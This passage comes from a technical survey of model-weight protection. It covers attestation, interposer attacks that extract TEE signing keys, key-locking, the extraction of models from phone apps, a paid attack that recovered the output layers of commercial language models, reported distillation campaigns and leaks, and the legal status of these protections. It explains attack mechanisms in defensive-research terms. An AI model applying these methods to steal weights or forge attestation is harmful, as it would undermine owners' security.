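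Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from low figures, but they compared the two modes on the same machine and published the unfavourable results too. Chrapek also found that the penalty shrinks with more simultaneous requests and longer inputs, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same on Nvidia's H200.

### Checking a distant machine

A model owner uses remote attestation to verify that a distant machine is running in a TEE before sending it the key to the weights. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software at launch and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The owner's server checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the expected one, and releases the decryption key only if both checks pass. For a confidential GPU, the server also checks a signed report from Nvidia's hardware.

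This solves the problem of where to put the key, but the owner has to trust the signature. The signature also doesn't show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found an attacker could redirect an attested connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

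### Physical attacks on server TEEs

Since 2025, researchers have broken all the main server TEEs with cheap hardware. Their devices, called interposers, sit between the processor and a memory module and record or change the traffic.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Read and changed protected memory in SGX, and also broke AMD's SEV |
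| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Extracted attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Read a protected TDX machine's memory and forged its attestation |

Battering RAM redirects the processor's requests to memory locations that should be off limits. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the attack needs only limited access to the server's motherboard and leaves no trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes a device made from second-hand electronics that only records memory traffic. The device obtained the attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

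*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) extended this approach to newer servers. The attack relies on the simpler memory encryption that allowed Intel to protect more memory. If the processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted version is identical, so an attacker can't read the data but can recognise when it is written there again.

This is enough to reveal a signing key. To sign a message, the software first fills a small table with numbers, then repeatedly looks up entries, using a secret number to select them. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry as the software writes it. When the software later reads an entry, the attacker recognises it and learns a few bits of the secret number. After enough lookups, they can calculate the signing key.

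An attacker with the signing key can sign a false report for software that runs with no protection. Chuang and colleagues also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. An owner who relied on these reports would send the model's decryption key to the attacker. The attacker wouldn't need access to the owner's servers, because a signing key from any trusted machine of the right type would work, including a machine they had bought.

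The DDRop attack (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) makes the memory module ignore selected writes. Encrypted memory doesn't record when data was written, so if a write is blocked, the old data still looks valid. The attacker uses this to keep old entries in the table that controls which memory a virtual machine can reach, and so gains access to the rest of the memory.

They can then overwrite the setting that stops the server's operator from inspecting a protected machine. The operator can't choose the new value, because the data is encrypted, but each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on debug mode. With debug mode on, the operator can copy the machine's memory, including any model weights in it, and then restore the original setting. Someone has to install the device, which takes minutes, but the rest of the attack runs in software.

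Intel and AMD don't treat physical attacks of this kind as faults to fix. Intel (2025) wrote that its promised protection did not cover WireTap or Battering RAM and that it would not register them as vulnerabilities. It recommended a stronger memory mode on newer processors against attacks such as Battering RAM. When this mode is active, DDRop can't switch on another machine's debug mode, but it can still forge an attestation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks were out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations.

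That position is reasonable for a company renting servers in a large cloud provider's guarded buildings. It offers little reassurance to an owner who installs a model on a customer's server, since the suspected thief has the machine and plenty of time. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. This would stop a thief from using a key taken from a machine bought elsewhere, but it rules out most customers' own hardware.

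Some attacks don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that lets the operator of an AMD server read a protected machine's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* describes another that recovers data a protected AMD machine has left in the processor's cache.

### Models that work badly without a key

Key-locking is meant to make a model's weights useless without a secret key, even to a thief who can read them. One method is to train the model on images scrambled with the key. Authorised users scramble each image with the same key before giving it to the model, and anyone who uses ordinary images should get bad results.

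Nagamori, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Access Control with Encrypted Feature Maps for Object Detection Models*, tested this on a network that finds objects in photographs. They divided each image into square blocks and shuffled the values within each block. The unprotected model had a mean average precision of 0.769 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Block width in pixels | Right key | Ordinary images, no key | Random wrong keys |
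|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 4 | 0.715 | 0.575 | 0.388 |
| 12 | 0.489 | 0.198 | 0.091 |

None of these settings worked well. With blocks of one pixel, the key only changes the order of the three colour channels, and the model works almost as well without the key. Larger blocks make a stolen model less accurate without the key, but they also destroy details that the network needs to locate objects, so paying customers get a worse model too. The same shuffling had worked well for image classifiers, which don't have to locate objects.

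Nagamori and colleagues therefore applied the key inside the network. The output of a convolutional layer is a stack of small images, one for each channel, and the key sets their order. Since every pixel stays in its place, the network can still locate objects. Authorised users got almost the same accuracy as with an unprotected model. A layer with 256 channels has 256! possible orders, or about 2^1684, compared with six for three colour channels.

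The number of possible keys overstates the security, because an attacker doesn't have to guess the whole order at once. ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio recovered the order of hundreds of columns by matching them to a public base model. A thief who guessed which layer was locked could also replace the shuffle with a small trainable layer. For 256 channels, this layer would have 65,536 weights, and the thief could train it on a modest number of labelled images without changing the rest of the network. Someone who obtained the key could permanently remove the lock by reordering the next layer's weights to match.

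Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN) stores the key in a chip. Each bit of the key determines whether the chip reverses the sign of a neuron's sum before applying the activation function. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the owner could store neuron A's weights as −2 and 1 and its bias as −1. For the inputs 3 and 1, A's sum is then −6. The authorised chip changes this to 6, and the network returns 20 as before. On any other chip, ReLU turns −6 into 0 and the network returns −10.

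This lock depends on the chip keeping the key secret, because a thief who extracted the key could reverse the signs in the file and run the network anywhere. If the owner had locked a fine-tuned public model, the thief might be able to identify the reversed neurons without the chip, because their weights would point in almost exactly the opposite direction to the public ones.

Trying wrong keys is a weak test of any lock, since a thief with some data would probably try fine-tuning. Experiments on scrambled weights suggest how well that would work, because a scrambled model without its correction is much like a locked model without its key. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning the scrambled weights directly worked worse than fine-tuning the public base model, and the attacker did well only after undoing most of the scrambling. A little fine-tuning is therefore unlikely to restore a thoroughly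 locked model by itself, but it can repair the remaining damage after a thief has worked out most of the key. Weaker locks take less work to break. With blocks four pixels wide, Nagamori and colleagues' detector scored 0.575 on ordinary images before any retraining.

### Costs and trust

| Protection | Cost in speed | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| File encryption | About a second to decrypt 8 GB | Everyone who can read the device's memory |
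| Cryptographic computing | 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | A hardness assumption, and usually that everyone follows the protocol |
| Whole model in a phone's TEE | First token 5% to 28% later, then 1% to 5% slower | The phone's chip and secure software |
| Confidential server | 1% to 18% less output when set up well | The chip makers, and whoever has physical access to the server |
| Key-locked model | Very little for reordering channels | Every user or chip that holds the key |

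By the same measure, ModelObfuscator made models about 1% slower and NeuroShield made them between 7.8% and 36.1% slower, while FLOB made them 62 times slower. A TEE that can use a fast chip therefore slows a model no more than some forms of obfuscation do. The main practical advantage of obfuscation is that it needs no help from a device's owner or manufacturer.

While a TEE remains secure, a thief can do no better than the black-box baseline. No practical weight-scrambling scheme has reliably limited an attack designed for it to that baseline. If the TEE is breached, the thief gets the exact weights and doesn't need to train a surrogate. Changing the encryption key afterwards won't stop the stolen copy from working.

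## What has been observed in deployed products and real disputes

Researchers have downloaded apps in bulk to look for the models inside, and they have found large numbers of models with no protection, even though encrypting a model file slows an app very little.

### Models inside phone apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of model protection. It covered 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, of which 1,468 contained models. Among the apps with models, 602 (41%) stored them without encryption. The share that encrypted their models was only 26% on Google Play, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores.

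The researchers identified encrypted files by measuring entropy, which is how unpredictable a file's bytes are on a scale from 0 to 8. Ordinary model files usually scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers counted a file as encrypted if it scored above 7.99 and wasn't merely compressed. They counted obfuscated files as unprotected because an attacker can still run them.

Sun and colleagues then used ModelXtractor to look for decrypted models in the phone's memory. They picked 82 apps and got the model to run in 29. Some of the others required a local bank account or phone number. The tool recovered models from 18 of the 29, or 62%, although the paper gives 66%. Because apps often share models, the recovered models put 347 apps at risk. One loan app had encrypted each model and then the archive containing them, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory.

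Obfuscation was once more common than encryption. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study that extracted 211 models from 16,500 Google Play apps and classed 39.2% of the models as obfuscated and 19.2% as encrypted. Sun and colleagues describe fairly simple obfuscation, such as removing readable text from the file or converting the model to C++ code. Later studies don't count obfuscated models separately, so they can't show whether developers have adopted stronger obfuscation like ModelObfuscator's.

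Nayan and colleagues also made their own count of the models in about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. They could take 48.81% of all the models, and 33.83% of the distinct ones, straight from the app packages. The share they could take rose between 2020 and 2023, despite greater awareness of the problem.

Nayan and colleagues suggest that developers leave models unprotected because they lack suitable tools. Most protection products work only with one vendor's software, and the few research tools focus on TensorFlow, which accounted for about 7% of the models in the study's sample.

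When the same researchers tried ModelXtractor on ten encrypted models, they recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps resisted the monitoring software, and others never ran their models. The tool also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. These failures reflect the tool's age more than the strength of encryption, as a newer attack showed the following year.

*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched 63,121 Google Play apps and found 403 that used TFLite, with 1,345 plain models and 21 encrypted ones. ModelXtractor's method recovered a third of the encrypted models, and the improved version in *THEMIS* recovered 19 of the 21. This version monitors the function calls an app makes while using an encrypted model and collects details that the copy in memory lacks, such as the format of the inputs and outputs.

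Li, Dang and colleagues (2022) conducted the largest search, covering more than seven million apps, for *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*. They collected 23,466 models and judged 520 to be encrypted, which is 2.2%, although the paper gives 0.25%. Another 175 were public models whose developers had only renamed the file.

| Study | Apps searched | Models found | Models without encryption | Encrypted models recovered |
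|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 6,522 | 65% | 18 of 29 |
| Li and colleagues | 7,259,232 | 23,466 | 98% | Not tried |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 210,000 | 16,500 | 49% | 0 of 10 |
| Huang and colleagues | 63,121 | 1,366 | 98% | 19 of 21 |

The shares differ so much partly because the studies looked for different files. Huang and colleagues searched for file names typical of TFLite, so they would have missed encrypted models with meaningless names. Sun and colleagues also searched folder names and software libraries. Most of their apps came from Chinese stores, where many developers buy already encrypted face-recognition models from companies such as SenseTime. The figures therefore don't show a trend over time, but every study found many unencrypted models.

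Apple's own models are often readable too. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems, including models that filter text messages and rank search results. The researchers found readable weights in 368 files and no encryption in any format their software recognised. Some of these cases are doubtful, because 43 of the 281 separate weight files passed the test for readable weights only on samples in which every number was the same.

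Apple compiles most of these models into an undocumented format that standard desktop tools can't open. The researchers wrote a converter that made 155 of 855 compiled models usable in those tools. Most of the rest lacked the type of program the converter needs, so the low success rate doesn't mean Apple had disguised them. Apple may see little reason to hide a text-message filter. The researchers didn't report the readable weights to Apple. They did report three other problems, which Apple declined to treat as security flaws.

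### From copying a file to using it

A thief also has to know what inputs a copied model needs and how to interpret its outputs. An app's code contains that information. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a tool called DeMistify automatically locates the model, identifies the parts of the app needed to run it, and generates a script that reuses them. It succeeded on 1,250 of 1,511 apps. The method can handle obfuscated code, which is a serious problem for structural obfuscation because the thief can take the disguised model and its custom library together.

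The app studies also found possible misuse. Sun and colleagues identified 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. The supplier Face++ charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline, so sharing one could save a lot of money. Some of those companies may have had a legitimate arrangement that the researchers couldn't see from the apps.

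Of 12 major vendors contacted after their models had leaked, five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another was waiting for hardware that could protect its models.

### What commercial services have revealed

Keeping a model on a server prevents these attacks, but its answers can still reveal part of its structure. Researchers have been using the answers from commercial prediction services to copy their models since about 2016. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang and Li, 2023) retested the main services, and many of its findings conflicted with earlier reports, so old results are a poor guide to a current service.

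In 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues published an attack on commercial language models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model's last layer turns a list of hidden numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the list had two numbers and the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, every set of 50,000 scores would be a mixture of the same two columns of weights. An attacker who collected enough sets could work out how many columns were being mixed, which is the length of the hidden list.

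The same calculation works on real models, whose hidden lists have a thousand numbers or more. For less than $20, the researchers recovered the output layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that their hidden lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. The recovered layers were correct except for an unknown table that mixed their columns. They also found the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden list and estimated that recovering its output layer would cost less than $2,000.

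The attack worked because the service showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise the score of any token they chose. An attacker could raise each token's score until it appeared among the most likely ones, then work out its original score. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them.

Structural obfuscation would not have stopped this attack. Adding dummy neurons to the last hidden layer leaves every score unchanged, so the attacker would still count the same number of independent columns. However, the attack recovered only one layer and did not produce a working copy.

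### Reported distillation campaigns

Copying a commercial model's behaviour takes many more queries, and AI companies say that competitors have done this on a large scale. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had evidence that DeepSeek had used answers from OpenAI's models for distillation. In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence team reported that one campaign had used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning.

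In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published the same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company accused | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

Anthropic based these accusations on internet addresses, account details and patterns in the requests. It did not present a watermark or fingerprint found in the companies' models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't check its logs. The logs could be evidence of who collected the answers, but not of how much the answers improved a later model.

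The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek had addressed the earlier accusation in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 and in the published exchanges with reviewers. It denied training R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but said its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by those models. That text could explain some similarities between R1's answers and those of OpenAI's models, so resemblance alone is weak evidence of deliberate distillation.

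### Leaked weights

Several known leaks began with people who had permission to use the model. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone posted them on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. Neither obfuscation nor encryption would have helped much, because the researchers needed a model they could run and modify.

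In January 2024, an unknown user published a language model called "miqu", and others noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Mensch described the leaked copy as watermarked but did not say publicly what the mark contained or whether it had identified the customer. The case shows that at least one company has watermarked models it gave to customers, but not how well the watermarks work.

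### Disputes about where a model came from

In May 2024, a group of developers that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model for text and images, and presented it as their own work. Users then noticed that, apart from some changed names, its code and structure closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest.

The most persuasive evidence of copying was that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo slips and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM's model. The MiniCPM team had trained its model to read them using images it had labelled itself and never published. The two Stanford students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

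The bamboo characters worked as a fingerprint, although nobody had planted them as a watermark. The test was convincing because an unrelated model was very unlikely to have that skill, let alone make the same errors. Renaming parts of the network hid nothing from people who compared the files or queried the model.

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared the spread of the attention weights in each layer of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied building Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model, but acknowledged using some open-source code. Critics questioned whether such a correlation was unusual for unrelated models. The group's online repository disappeared, and no court or independent examiner settled the dispute.

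Measures of this kind later did well in the benchmark by Shao and colleagues, so the evidence was worth answering. But the accusers chose the measure themselves, and a neutral examiner would have needed results for many unrelated models before drawing a conclusion. The dispute was mainly about credit, because Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that allowed others to modify it.

Both disputes arose because the accused had published their weights. A company that ran a stolen model on its own server could hide the weights and filter suspicious queries, so the known cases can't show how many thefts have succeeded. Successful deterrence is equally hard to observe, because the owner never finds out when someone opens a disguised model, fails to understand it and gives up. The app studies count only the models that a thief could take, so they don't measure actual thefts or deterrence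 either.

### What the law makes of these protections

Technical protection can help an owner in court even when it fails to stop a thief. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive requires "reasonable steps". Encryption or obfuscation can help show that the owner met this requirement, as can contracts and limits on access. An owner who put an unprotected model file in a public app would find it much harder to argue that the model was secret.

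US trade-secret law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. The EU trade-secrets directive also allows people to take apart a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. A customer who reverse-engineers an obfuscated network may therefore not have broken trade-secret law. A contract that forbids reverse engineering could matter more than how well the network is obfuscated.

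Distillation raises a different question, because the service willingly gives its answers to customers. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a company's rivals had used software to collect huge numbers of insurance quotes from its public website. A US appeals court held that taking the quotes in bulk could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI company might make the same argument, but the case concerned a database, not a trained model.

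US copyright law also prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The measure must normally require "information, or a process or a treatment" authorised by the copyright owner for access. Encryption and key-locking fit this description better than renaming layers, which still lets anyone open the file.

A lock may not legally count as an access control if there is an easy way around it. In *Lexmark v. Static Control Components* (2004), a US appeals court found that a printer's authentication check did not control access to a program that owners could read directly from the printer's memory. A model that checks for a key but leaves its weights in an unencrypted file seems open to the same objection. It is also unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all, since a training process produced them without a human author.

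Chinese courts have protected a model more directly. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, sued the company behind the camera app B612 over a filter that turned people into comic-book characters. In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling of unfair competition after finding that the two filters' models were highly similar in structure and parameters. Such a comparison requires access to both models, as CANON's strongest results do. Disguising a model by reordering and rescaling its weights would have made the comparison harder.

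No published ruling appears to have relied on a watermark embedded in a model. It is therefore unknown what false-positive rate a judge would accept, or how a court would treat a watermark that the owner could read only after using the original model to restore the order of the suspect model's weights.

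## Surveys that compare the protection schemes

There are few direct comparisons of these protections because researchers usually test one kind of scheme at a time. Four surveys compare the different kinds. Lederer and colleagues published theirs in 2023, when most schemes protected image classifiers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) focuses on attackers who copy a model by querying a service. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (May 2026) and the survey of phone-based AI by Huang and colleagues (July 2026) cover models on devices.

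| Survey | Works covered | Categories of protection | Basis of the ratings | View of obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederer and colleagues | 36 protection schemes | Watermarks, fingerprints, access control | Whether the designers tested a property or only claimed it | Protection claimed, not shown |
| Zhao and colleagues | More than 260 references | Sorted by attack, defence and computing environment | Published work | Not among the defences named in the introduction |
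| *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* | 17 attack papers and 44 defence papers, all peer-reviewed | Splitting the model, access control, obfuscation, and two kinds of TEE improvement | Published results | Effective against reverse engineering and theft |
| Huang and colleagues | 26 defences | Obfuscation, authorisation, TEEs, watermarks | Results and costs from the schemes' own papers | Helps, but running the model exposes what it hides |

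The counts are approximate. Lederer and colleagues give a total of 36, but in their tables they rate 31 watermarks and fingerprints and 11 access-control schemes. The May review mentions 71 works in its introduction but 61 in its selection table. The review has no category for watermarks, probably because its search for defences included "obfuscation" and "trusted execution" but not "watermark".

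### Ratings that rest on the designers' own tests

Lederer and colleagues use one symbol for a property that a scheme's designers tested and another for one they only claimed. Of the 31 watermarks and fingerprints, 29 have the "tested" symbol for robustness, but this shows only that the designers tried some attacks. Another table in the survey lists published attacks that defeated many of these schemes. For example, distillation removes the watermark of Uchida and colleagues, which is rated as tested.

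The survey also lists 19 schemes that nobody had yet broken, and cautions that many were new and had faced few attacks. One of the 19 was RIGA, but dummy neurons later made its watermark message unreadable. Lederer and colleagues found that hardly anyone except the designers had tested the access-control schemes.

Only one scheme in the survey, DeepObfuscation, is designed to hide the architecture. It trains a short chain of simple layers to imitate each complicated block of the network, and the owner distributes the imitation. This goes beyond structural obfuscation in the strict sense, because it can change the outputs slightly. Unlike renaming or adding layers, it removes the original design from the file, so a tool like DLModelExplorer cannot recover it, but a thief still gets a working model.

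Another scheme in the survey uses structural obfuscation to stop thieves from adapting a model. It splits neurons into groups that together give the original output but are very sensitive to small changes in their weights, then adds decoy neurons. Fine-tuning a stolen copy should therefore ruin its predictions. A thief might get around this by merging the split neurons first, as CANON does, but the survey doesn't report any test of this attack.

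*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* is more favourable to obfuscation, but later evidence doesn't support its assessment. It describes GroupCover's scrambling as random and says an attacker learns nothing useful from it. But GroupCover groups weights by similarity, and an attacker in *MirageNet*'s tests did slightly better than the black-box baseline. The review also says ModelObfuscator resists tools that read model files. It includes the *DynaMO* paper but omits that paper's successful attack on ModelObfuscator.

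Huang and colleagues do mention that attack and explain the general problem. An obfuscated model must still compute the original function for authorised users, so the information needed to recover it appears while the model runs. However, their summary of costs and benefits includes some figures that later attacks have undermined. They report that ModelObfuscator reduces structural similarity to 0.67, but DLModelExplorer recovered structures with a similarity of 0.98. They also repeat the claim from ArrowCloak's own paper that it improves protection 6.5-fold, but ArrowRevelio and Collapse have both defeated ArrowCloak.

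### The lack of a common test

None of these surveys tests obfuscation, watermarking and encryption against the same attacker. Lederer and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and the May review all compile other people's results. Zhao and colleagues list a classification, a literature review, an assessment of wider effects and an online collection of papers as their contributions, but no new experiments.

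Surveys can mislead when they combine results that measure different things. The May review gives a success range of 33.83% to 99% for attacks that steal models. The lower figure is the share of distinct models that researchers could take straight from Android apps. The upper figure is the accuracy of a tool that reconstructed 18 well-known models from compiled programs. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger.

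Researchers have run the same tests on different schemes within a single family. Lederer and colleagues cite a 2018 study that tried fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting on five watermarks. More recently, Zhou and colleagues experimented on scrambled weights, and Nasery and colleagues attacked ten black-box schemes. To compare different families, researchers would have to give the same thief several protected versions of one model, then test how well each stolen copy works and whether the owner can identify it.

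The May review describes a study in which researchers recorded how long each operation took on a phone's graphics chip and used the timings to identify the network's architecture. The method was 100% accurate when the compiler's optimisation level was fixed, and 97.2% accurate when the operators had obfuscated names. This is direct evidence that renaming does little against an attacker who can time the computation, but the test didn't include extra layers or fused operators.

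### Schemes and attackers

The table combines the surveys with the evidence from the earlier sections. The last attacker already has a copy and wants to run it.

| Scheme | Unpacking the app | Watching the model run | Side channels | Queries | Reuse of a stolen copy | Main cost | Best-known defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural obfuscation of model files | Stops standard tools | Little protection | Almost none | None | None, as the copy still works | About 1% slower, 20% to 28% more memory | DLModelExplorer |
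| Obfuscation of compiled programs | Hinders decompilers | Hinders analysis with random inputs | Not tested | None | None, as the program still runs | 8% to 36% slower (NeuroShield) or 62 times slower (FLOB) | None published, but valid inputs are an untested threat |
| Weight obfuscation with a TEE | Hides the exact weights | Same, while the TEE holds | Outside the usual guarantee | None | Exposed part works badly until repaired | Corrections and data transfer at each protected layer | Collapse, ArrowRevelio |
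| File encryption | Strong | None after decryption | None after decryption | None | None after decryption | About a second for 8 GB | Copying the model from memory |
| Cryptographic computing | Hides weights, not architecture | Same | Architecture already visible | None | Encrypted copy is useless without the key | 1,000 to 100,000 times slower | Possible recovery of weights where a design reveals intermediate results |
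| Whole model in a TEE | Strong | Strong while the TEE holds | Often outside the guarantee | None | None after a breach | Up to 28% delay on a phone, 1% to 18% less output on a server | TEE.fail, DDRop |
| Key-locked model | Copy works badly | Weak if the key is in memory | Depends on whether the key leaks | None | Good until the thief removes the lock | From almost nothing to a much slower start | Learning the lock from its inputs and outputs |
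| White-box watermark | None | None | None | Distillation usually removes it | Proof, if the owner can read the weights | Usually a small change in accuracy | Dummy neurons, unless the owner kept the original |
| Black-box watermark | None | None | None | Ordinary triggers rarely survive distillation | Proof through queries | Some odd answers, sometimes lower accuracy | A service that filters queries and answers |
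| Fingerprint | None | None | None | Comparing weights doesn't reveal the teacher | Proof, most reliable with access to the weights | No change to the model | Distillation |

Huang and colleagues report some of the schemes' overheads and accuracy losses. DynaMO uses 28.1% more working memory. MMGuard, which ties a model to one app, lengthens start-up by 50% to 69%, or 449 milliseconds on average. THEMIS can add a black-box watermark to a finished neural network for phones, but this may reduce accuracy by up to 12.76% when the owner has no labelled data.

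The attack listed as defeating key-locked models targets a scheme that passes each input through a secret preparation step. According to Lederer and colleagues, a thief who could observe enough of that step's inputs and outputs could bring the model's accuracy to within 5% to 15% of the original.

No scheme in the table both keeps a model secret and proves who owns it, so an owner who wants both has to combine at least two.

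### Protections that interfere with each other

Lederer and colleagues warn that protections may interfere if they change the same parts of a model. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, tested this by training more than 1,000 image classifiers. They combined three ways of checking ownership with two other protections, differentially private training and adversarial training. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can influence the model and adds noise, to stop attackers from telling whose data the owner used. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist adversarial examples.

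Three of the six pairs of protection schemes conflicted. The clearest case was a black-box watermark combined with differentially private training. The model has to memorise 100 trigger images for the watermark, but differentially private training is designed to prevent memorisation.

| Dataset | Triggers answered as planted, watermark alone | With private training | With private training for the ordinary data only |
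|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97% | 36% | 97% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 97% | 12% | 67% |

Szyller and Asokan counted a drop of more than 30 percentage points as a conflict, but a drop that large doesn't always destroy the owner's evidence. The averages for the digit and clothing models are still above the 28 matches that an unrelated ten-class model would almost never reach. But the clothing average is so close to that threshold that some models would fall below it, and a thief could push others below by spoiling only a few more answers. The CIFAR-10 watermark is almost entirely lost, but that model had little value to a thief because private training had already reduced its accuracy on ordinary images from 92% to 38%.

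The last column shows a partial solution, training on the triggers separately without the privacy limits. Szyller and Asokan question whether the whole model still counts as differentially private.

When black-box watermarking was combined with adversarial training, the watermark survived but made the adversarial training less effective. Accuracy on adversarial examples fell from 69% to 51% for the clothing models and from 82% to 65% for the CIFAR-10 models. Adversarial training erased a different kind of mark, which the owner adds by slightly changing the training images.

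The third ownership check, a fingerprint called dataset inference, worked with both protections but had a more serious fault. When the researchers split CIFAR-10 in half and trained one model on each half, the fingerprint wrongly identified the second model as a copy of the first, with a reported p-value of 10^−12.

In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) attribute conflicts between protections to two causes. A later protection may overwrite an earlier one's changes or remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on. They used these causes to predict whether 30 untested combinations would work, then tested them. Their predictions had a balanced accuracy of 86%, which is the average of their accuracy on combinations that work and on those that don't. A simpler rule, which assumes that protections are compatible if they act at different stages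 of training and use, scored 36%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Neither set of experiments included obfuscation or encryption. Encrypting a model file shouldn't affect a watermark, because decryption restores every weight exactly. Obfuscation is more likely to damage the watermark, because it may rewrite the weights that carry the message.

### Obfuscating a model that carries a watermark

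Suppose an owner embeds a white-box watermark and then runs an obfuscation tool on the finished model. In the earlier example of Uchida and colleagues' scheme, the marked weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) gave sums of 0.9 and −0.6, so the message was 10.

Some kinds of obfuscation leave this message intact. Renaming a layer doesn't change its weights. Halving all the weights in the layer, as DynaMO might, gives sums of 0.45 and −0.3, so the message is still 10. But a tool could also divide one channel in the layer below by 10 and multiply the third marked weight by 10 to compensate. The network's answers wouldn't change, but the weights would become (0.5, −0.2, 1), the sums 2.7 and 0.3, and the message 11. Reordering the channels can also change the message, so an owner who obfuscates the network can accidentally destroy the message with the same changes a thief would use.

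An owner who records every reordering and scaling factor can reverse this damage and read the message, as long as the thief has copied the file unchanged. The owner could also embed the watermark after obfuscating the model, so that the message matches the order of the weights in the released file. Neither method is enough if the thief rearranges the model again. The owner would then usually need to compare the copy with the original, as in CANON's successful tests.

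A behaviour-based mark avoids this problem, because exact structural obfuscation leaves the planted answers unchanged no matter where it moves the weights. VeilNN changes some answers, so the owner would have to test the triggers on every user's version. NeuroShield could also conflict with the mark, because an abstract trigger image may well push a neuron outside its usual range and activate the fake operators. The protected program might then give the wrong answer to the inputs that are supposed to identify it. The owner could include the triggers when setting the ranges, but nobody appears to have tested this combination.
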